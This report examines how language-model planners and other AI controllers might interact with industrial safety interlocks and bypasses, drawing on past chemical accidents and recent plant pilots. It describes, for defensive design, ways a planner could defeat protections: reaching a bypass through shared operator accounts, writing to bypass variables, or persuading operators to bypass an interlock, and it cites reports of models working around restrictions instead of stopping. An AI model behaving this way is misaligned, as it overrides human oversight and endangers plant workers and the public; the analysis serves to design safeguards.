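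Operators can also mistake a real warning for a nuisance. During the Bayer start-up, a high-level trip kept stopping the centrifuges that separated methomyl crystals from liquid. A faulty relay was causing other stoppages, and the operators thought the two problems were linked. They bypassed the trip and ran the centrifuges by hand. The level was actually high because the methomyl had failed to crystallise. The same fault led to the explosion, because the methomyl stayed in the liquid and later reached the residue treater.

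A language model might help here without access to the controls. Parham describes a system in which models compare a plant's drawings, hazard analyses, change records and incident reports, flag conflicts between these documents, and show the evidence for each answer. For the heater, such a system might find that the trip's documented limit differs from the one in the hazard analysis. An engineer could then check which limit is right.

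### Deliberate interference

Attackers can also target protections directly. In the 2017 Triton intrusion, they used malware to reach a safety controller at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Software can therefore reach a programmable safety instrumented system (SIS), and a permit system does not stop someone who acts without requesting a permit.

### What a planner may do with a bypass

The permissions in this table are inferences from IEC 61511's bypass rules and the accidents at Illiopolis and Institute. The rules do not mention planners, and no language model played a part in either accident.

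| Stage | What the planner may do | What it may not do | Reason for the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Report a faulty instrument and draft the form | Submit the request | A planner told to maximise production has a motive to remove whatever stops it |
| Risk assessment | List other bypasses and planned work | Decide that the risk is acceptable | Its records may be wrong or incomplete |
| Approval | Nothing | Approve, or act as one of several approvers | Each approver should make an independent judgement |
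| Activation | Read the bypass status | Activate a bypass or force a signal | The error would disable the protection at once |
| Substitute protection | Show the operator relevant readings | Replace the operator or a device | The planner may itself cause the low flow |
| Timing | Send reminders | Set or extend the limit, or be the only clock | A fixed timer is simpler and easier to test |
| Removal | Point out that a bypass is overdue | Clear it or close the request | It cannot confirm that the repaired trip works |

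The planner is barred from clearing a bypass, even though removing one restores protection, because the heater may trip needlessly if the technician still has the flow meter disconnected. Closing only the bypass request would do more harm, because the records would then show a working trip while the real one was still disabled.

A plant also has to check whether the planner can reach a bypass indirectly. A note in IEC's 2003 edition warns that if people select bypasses in the control system and send them to the SIS, a control-system fault may stop the SIS from acting, in which case the control system becomes safety-related. By the same reasoning, a planner that can write to the variable behind a bypass request becomes safety-related, even if nobody meant to give it that access.

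Shared accounts can also let a planner bypass an interlock. A planner working through an operator's screen at a plant like Bayer's might have the access of a supervisor who had stayed logged in. An instruction in the prompt never to use a bypass would be weak protection. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported cases of its models working around restrictions instead of stopping. The planner's account should therefore have no permission to use a bypass, and the safety system should reject the command from any account.

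### Whether a planner could persuade an operator

A planner that cannot bypass an interlock could still recommend that an operator do so. How often operators would follow such advice is unknown, but the two accidents suggest they might be open to it when they are busy and a safeguard blocks the next step of the job. At Illiopolis a valve would not open, and at Institute a heater could not quite reach its target.

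Suppose an operator at a plant like Bayer's asks a planner why the feed valve is closed. The planner searches the logs, finds that earlier shifts bypassed the temperature interlock at 130 °C without trouble, and might present this as the usual solution. The answer would be true and well sourced but would leave out the hot solvent that had made those start-ups safe. Written advice could also make an informal habit look like an approved procedure.

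The same kind of assistant could have helped at Illiopolis. The operator there had no pressure reading on his floor and no easy way to ask for one. If he could have asked why the valve was stuck and been told that D310 was running at 70 psi, he would probably have realised that he was at the wrong reactor. Banning an assistant from discussing interlocks would prevent this useful answer as well as the harmful one.

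A reasonable compromise is for the planner to identify the interlock, show the live measurement behind it and refer the operator to a supervisor. It should not suggest a bypass as a way to continue. Developers can test this before installation by giving the planner cases where an interlock blocks a start-up and checking what it recommends, although the tests will probably miss some bad advice.

### Barriers that would still hold

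A key-operated bypass switch prevents a planner from bypassing an interlock on its own, provided that the switch physically enables the bypass and is not just another program input. The planner could still persuade an operator who has the key to use it. It is safer to have a supervisor keep the key and come to the equipment, much as Borden's hazard analysis team recommended in 1992.

An alarm or lamp that the safety system controls would show the rest of the shift that a trip is bypassed, whatever the planner reports. At Illiopolis, the operators upstairs might have learned from such a signal that someone had opened the valve on purpose. The signal could also suspend the planner's write access until the trip is back in service.

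The manual shutdown button should still work during the bypass, as long as the bypass does not disable it and it does not depend on the safety PLC. A relief valve also remains in service, but the plant should check whether the valve's designers relied on the bypassed interlock, as the designers at Institute did.

A second person's approval is only as reliable as the information they have. If the planner writes the request and summarises the heater's condition for the supervisor, a single mistake can mislead both the operator and the supervisor. The supervisor should read the flow and tube temperatures from the instruments before signing.

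## Pilot deployments in working plants

No company covered here has reported letting a language model choose and write setpoints on its own at a refinery or chemical plant. The AI controller with the longest public record, at a Japanese chemical plant, is not a language model. As far as the suppliers have disclosed, the language models in the other industrial pilots advise operators, answer questions, or turn written procedures into instructions that people check.

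| Deployment | Kind of AI | What it can change | Who approves | Active protections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENEOS Materials, Yokkaichi, Japan | Reinforcement learning | The opening of two valves | Nobody for each move, but operators can stop it | Fixed limits, alarms, interlocks and other safety systems |
| Borouge, Ruwais, Abu Dhabi | "Agentic AI" and machine learning; any use of a language model undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
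| TotalEnergies, Port Arthur, Texas | Machine-learning forecasts; language models in an unclear role | Nothing directly | Operators, who make every change | Undisclosed |
| VivaWild beverage plant | Fixed rules for alarms, a language model for questions | Nothing | Plant staff | The existing control program and the rule-based alarms |
| Emerson's early users in power and water | "AI agents" of an undisclosed type | Undisclosed | Operators | Undisclosed |

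### ENEOS Materials at Yokkaichi

ENEOS Materials makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. A distillation column separates it from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. The liquid level in the column has to stay steady to protect product quality, and the column should be heated with as much waste heat as possible to save steam. Rain or snow can upset this balance by suddenly cooling the air. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026) reports that operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes because conventional automation had not solved the problem.

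The replacement uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score. Yokogawa, a control-system supplier, developed the algorithm with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. The algorithm sets the valve openings directly, so it acts as the controller, the role with the most authority. But its task is narrow, and it does not take instructions from text as a planner does.

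The project began in August 2020 and gave the AI control in stages:

1. **Simulator.** Engineers built a simulation of the plant, and the algorithm learned on that instead of on the real column.
2. **Review.** They checked the trained controller against past data, including periods when something had gone wrong, and then against live data. If they could not explain its behaviour or see a clear energy benefit, they went back to training.
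3. **Human entry.** For six months, operators reviewed the valve settings that the AI recommended and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS.
4. **Closed loop.** The AI then set the valves itself, within rule-based limits. The existing alarms, interlocks and other safety systems stayed active, and operators could switch back to ordinary DCS control.

According to Yokogawa (2022), the company built the AI system and JSR, which owned the plant at the time, evaluated its safety. The two companies also planned how staff would respond if the AI malfunctioned. Having the owner evaluate safety is sensible because it knows the plant's hazards and has less interest than the vendor in selling the controller.

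The first closed-loop run lasted 35 days, from January 17 to February 21, 2022, with no manual takeover and no off-specification product. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls during the run from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The operators could stop it themselves, but some apparently felt they needed permission. A plant that connects a planner should tell operators beforehand that they can switch it off without asking.

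Yokogawa (2023) reports that the controller then ran for almost a year, while the outside temperature varied by about 40 °C, and used 40 percent less steam to maintain the liquid level than manual control had. An article in Control Global, sponsored by Yokogawa, reports that by September 2026 the system had been running for more than four years without problems related to the model.

Those four years cover more than one version of the controller. Yokogawa reported in 2023 that the same model could stay in use after changes to the plant during a maintenance shutdown. It later wrote in a customer story that a new, more stable version started in April 2022, after a scheduled shutdown. The two accounts can both be true. The staff were also working on another version and planned to return to the current one if they were disappointed with the new one.

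Yoshiro Sakura, a manager in ENEOS's production technology department, told Control Global that the company did not want to replace conventional control where it already worked. It looked for a task that still needed frequent manual action and had a clear objective and useful data. A planner for unfamiliar faults would have none of these advantages, because engineers cannot rehearse in a simulator a fault that nobody has thought of.

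### Borouge and Honeywell at Ruwais

The Ruwais pilot has a much broader aim, but far less information about it is public. In June 2025, the petrochemical company Borouge (2025) announced that it would work with Honeywell on the industry's "first AI-driven control room" for full-scale, real-time operation. The companies planned to use machine learning and agentic AI (software that takes a series of steps towards a goal), but they did not mention a language model.

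After trials in 2025, Borouge announced in January 2026 that it had completed a proof of concept in a live production environment. It wrote that the results "indicate the potential" for up to 20 percent more efficiency, 20 percent less downtime, and up to 15 percent lower operating costs. All three figures are projections, and Borouge did not disclose how long the trials lasted, which units they covered, or what it compared the results with.

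On June 9, 2026, Honeywell (2026) introduced Experion Cognition, the product used in the trial, as an addition to its Experion control system. In place of the earlier percentages, Honeywell cited "potential for significant increase in plant efficiency". It also reported that the product had predicted alarms an average of 5 to 10 minutes ahead, but this figure came from several pilots and was not specific to Ruwais. Honeywell planned to start selling the product in the third quarter of 2026. Neither company appears to have published measured results from Ruwais since the announcement, and Borouge said its next step was further demonstration.

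Honeywell described the product in more detail at its June 2026 user conference, but not how it is configured at Ruwais. Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026) explains that a small language model reads a plant's written procedures and turns them into automated work instructions. If no procedure exists, the software interviews an engineer. The plant's experts verify every instruction before operators can use it. Colin Hams of Honeywell said the system does not generate instructions while the plant is responding to a problem, because AI can hallucinate.

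The language model is therefore closer to a coding assistant than to a planner. Other agents, some using machine learning and some fixed rules, monitor the plant for abnormal conditions. If the experts miss an error in an instruction, it could stay hidden until the relevant condition occurs, as with faulty PLC code, and may then recur every time the condition does.

Experion Cognition can also act in a closed loop. In Control Global's example, the system automatically replaces a drifted sensor's reading with a calculated value. On the fired heater, this could keep the flow loop working while a technician replaces the meter. But a calculated flow that was too high would cause the same error in the loop as a stuck meter does, and also in minimum fire if that used the same value. A plant should therefore review such a substitution as carefully as a change to an interlock.

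Honeywell's staff have described the approval of these actions in two ways. In Control Global's *Experion puts an expert AI assistant at each user's elbow* (2026), Graeme Laycock of Honeywell explains that the system carries out changes the user has accepted, and that the user can pause it to review its planned actions. Control Global's *Experion updates advance modular upgrades, AI operations and cybersecurity* (2026) reports that it can also "autonomously execute approved actions". Under the second description, the approval might come from an expert who checked the instruction months earlier and could not know, as an operator might, that the spare pump would be out for maintenance when the action runs.

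The product's separation from the safety system is clearer. Johan School of Honeywell told the conference that, by default, the Experion environments have no access to the safety controller, its databases or its application. The AI software normally runs on its own level 3 hardware, without an internet connection. These are good defaults but, as in any integrated system, they depend on configuration.

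Experion Cognition can also help engineers write new control logic. In Honeywell's example, a user asks for a fourth boiler modelled on the third, and the software produces drawings, control strategies, display screens and test scripts. Because the software produces both the logic and its tests, the same misunderstanding could affect both, as happened in the PLCWorld experiments. Someone who did not use the tool should therefore write at least the tests for alarms and interlocks.

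Honeywell's public statements differ on how much autonomy to expect. The June announcement promised "autonomous control rooms", but *Honeywell Technologies CEO says 50 years of automation have gotten too complex* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that chief executive Vimal Kapur had predicted in April that systems would be "more augmented and less autonomous". In October, the company launched a separate AI platform for buildings, and its technology chief said customers had not fully switched on the autonomous mode.

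### TotalEnergies at Port Arthur

TotalEnergies has published more useful results from a more modest pilot. Its refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, began working with Honeywell in October 2024 on what became Experion Operations Assistant. The two companies tried it on a delayed coker, a unit that heats heavy oil until it breaks down into lighter products and solid coke. *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (Control Global, 2026) reports the results, which were presented by Thomas Klein, a process control specialist at the refinery.

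| Use | Started | Reported result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting dips in steam pressure | May 2025 | Warnings 10 to 18 minutes earlier than before | Trial closed after a year; operators acted on at least two alerts |
| Predicting when to switch coke drums | July 2025 | 75 percent accuracy for drum levels | Dropped |
| Predicting when to clear coke from heater tubes | July 2025 | About 75 percent accuracy over a cycle of 28 to 30 days | Klein sees strong potential for scheduling |
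| Advising on alarms | January 2026 | Guidance for more than 300 signals | Extended evaluation |

All four uses give advice, and operators make any changes themselves. The language models' role is less clear, because neither company has explained which of the four results depended on one. Klein said that working with language models was new to him, but the steam forecasts use inputs such as the pressure's volatility and rate of change, which suggests conventional machine learning. For the alarm guidance, AI models work offline from past events and plant drawings, and the refinery's experts approved the results. Honeywell (2026) said in its March launch announcement that the product uses language models to analyse plant data in real time and warn operators of problems.

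The steam warnings have the most direct link to safety. A dip in steam pressure can trip a compressor, shut down the plant and force it to burn off gas in the flare. With more notice, operators can cut steam to less important equipment first. The assistant could therefore reduce how often the plant's protections have to act, without being able to issue commands itself.

The accuracy figures are hard to interpret. Control Global quotes Klein as saying that the steam model's accuracy "increased by 85%", which might mean that it reached 85 percent or that it rose by 85 percent from an unstated starting point. Accuracy is also a poor measure for rare events. If the pressure dipped in 2 of every 100 periods, a model that never warned of a dip would be 98 percent accurate. Counts of missed dips and false warnings would be much more informative.

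The drum forecast was about as accurate as the heater forecast, but it failed because operators also decide when to switch drums based on conditions the model did not cover. Klein reports that this use was dropped, which makes the rest of his account more believable.

Control Global reports on two other Honeywell pilots but gives no measurements for either. It reports that Chevron improved its response to alarms, and that ADNOC Gas tried the agents for faulty sensors and process anomalies in late 2025. The ADNOC Gas trial "demonstrated potential" to reduce unplanned downtime.

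### A language model at a beverage plant

The language model's role is clearest at the VivaWild Beverages plant. *Hybrid AI and LLM-Enabled Agent-Based Real-Time Decision Support Architecture* (González-Potes, Martínez-Castro and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-month deployment on the plant's cleaning system, which pumps water, alkali, acid and sanitiser through the equipment to clean it without taking it apart.

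Fixed rules classify the state of each cleaning stage from sensor data and raise the alarms. The language model answers operators' questions about the same data. For example, a flow 10 percent below its best value may be acceptable and set off no alarm, but if it recurs over several cleaning runs, the pump may be wearing out. Staff decide whether to schedule maintenance, and the deployment did not change the program that controls the cleaning.

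González-Potes and colleagues monitored 24 cleaning runs and chose three to analyse, one normal, one with early signs of wear and one with several deviations at once. The plant cleans its equipment one to three times a day, which would amount to roughly 180 to 550 runs in six months, so even the 24 are a small share. The researchers present the work as a test of feasibility and do not claim that the results apply to plants in general.

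The sanitising stages stayed within specification throughout the three runs. This result describes the cleaning system, which the language model did not control. The model's answers had a median numerical error below 3 percent in the samples that the researchers checked. The median does not show how large the worst error was, and even a 3 percent error could matter near a limit. If a stage had to reach 80 °C but reached only 78 °C, an answer 3 percent too high would make it look like a pass.

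The fixed rules would still raise an alarm in that case, because they use the measurement and not the model's answer. This is a good reason to divide the work as the researchers did. An operator could still believe the answer and dismiss the alarm.

### Power, water and other deployments

In July 2026, the automation supplier Emerson (2026) announced five AI agents for power plants and water utilities, due for release that autumn. They monitor the plant, recommend actions and act only with human approval. Emerson has not disclosed what equipment the agents can change once an operator approves, or whether they use language models. An older Emerson product, Ovation Virtual Advisor, already answers questions in ordinary language.

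Emerson describes two early deployments without naming the sites. In one, an automatic sequence was held up by a failed permissive, a type of interlock that requires a condition to be true before the next step can start. An agent found the failed permissive in seconds, when finding it by hand could have taken hours. The operator at Illiopolis did not have this kind of help. Emerson has published no count of wrong diagnoses.

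Brian Ashcraft, an engineering specialist at Dow, told Chemical Processing that the company had tested AspenTech's AVA assistant on a couple of process-control applications with mixed results. Dow's experts learned little from it that their existing tools did not show them. Dow has not released AVA to operators because it costs too much for the value it provides. Emerson is nevertheless adding AVA agents to its simulation and planning programs, according to Cassels (2026) in *Emerson adds AI agents to engineering, production software*. Those programs do not control equipment directly.

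Systems with more authority generally seem to use AI other than language models. Chemical Processing reports that ExxonMobil has deployed adaptive process-control software across 20 PLCs to optimise production at 100 oil wells, but does not mention a language model. In China, SUPCON (2026) advertises a system that optimises plants in a closed loop in real time, which implies write access. Its central model, TPT, learns from series of plant measurements, and ManufacturingTomorrow (2026) distinguishes it from standard language models. SUPCON also promotes agentic AI, but it is unclear whether a language model issues any of the commands. *A Pathway to Industrial AI for Process Industry*, by SUPCON's founder, Chu, reports many practical applications of TPT but names no plants and gives no measurements.

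The closest public example of a language-model planner with real authority comes from outside industry. NVIDIA's *AI Copilot Keeps Berkeley's X-Ray Particle Accelerator on Track* describes an assistant at the Advanced Light Source in California that uses Gemini, Claude or ChatGPT to write code and help prepare and run experiments, either autonomously or with a person in the loop. NVIDIA, which makes its processor, says the assistant cuts preparation work by a factor of 100. Accelerators have serious hazards too, but success at one is weak evidence of how a planner would perform in a plant with a furnace full of flammable liquid.

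Mark Luciw of the consultancy ARC Advisory Group told Chemical Processing that much of what suppliers now market as "AI" is predictive analytics and old algorithms with new terminology. This makes it difficult to count the plants that use language models, and buyers may learn nothing about planners from the good record of an "AI" product.

### What the pilots show about safety

Of these pilots, only ENEOS has a long enough record for a rough calculation. By the statistical rule applied earlier to the heater, 35 days without a dangerous error rule out only rates above about 31 a year. Four years rule out rates above about 0.75 a year, which is still higher than the 0.14 a year that the heater's company could accept at most. Even this calculation favors the system, because it treats "no model-related problems" as no dangerous errors and ignores the change of version.

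A clean record also does not show how much of the result came from the controller and how much from its protections. If the fixed limits at Yokkaichi had blocked a bad valve command every week, the column might still have made good butadiene for four years. Sakura stressed that the AI was never the only safety barrier. To judge the AI, an outsider would need to know how often it reached its limits, how often alarms and interlocks acted, and how often operators switched it off. Neither ENEOS nor Yokogawa gives these numbers in the accounts cited here.

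The absence of reported accidents is also weak evidence, because serious accidents are rare. In the earlier example, a planner that made ruptures ten times more likely still led to only about one rupture per heater every 230 years. A pilot that ran a hundred such heaters for a year would have a 64 percent chance of no ruptures, and it would then look like a success.

In the advisory pilots, errors would instead reach the plant through people. Ashcraft worries that an operator will carry out a recommendation without understanding why the process changed. Dave Strobhar, a specialist in operator performance, has seen something similar with conventional advanced control. When a cooling fan's belt broke, one operator foresaw that the software would cut the feed, adjusted it and held production steady during the repair. Another operator could explain a feed cut only by saying that the software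 had done it. None of the pilots' reported results include how often operators followed bad advice or missed a problem that the AI also missed.

Most of the results also come from companies with something to sell. Control Global's *Honeywell Users Group* (2026), which lists its conference coverage, marks the articles as sponsored, including the one on Port Arthur. The figures may still be accurate, but suppliers have little reason to publicise a pilot that went badly. Dow's doubts and the dropped drum forecast are valuable partly because such reports are uncommon.

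The pilots are better evidence for a way of introducing AI than for the safety of any particular system. ENEOS kept its existing protections, limited the AI to two valves and had people enter its recommendations for six months before it could act. A plant could introduce a language-model planner in the same stages, but would need more time to see enough unusual situations. If operators recorded every proposal they rejected and why, the human-entry stage would also provide the error rate needed for the risk calculation.
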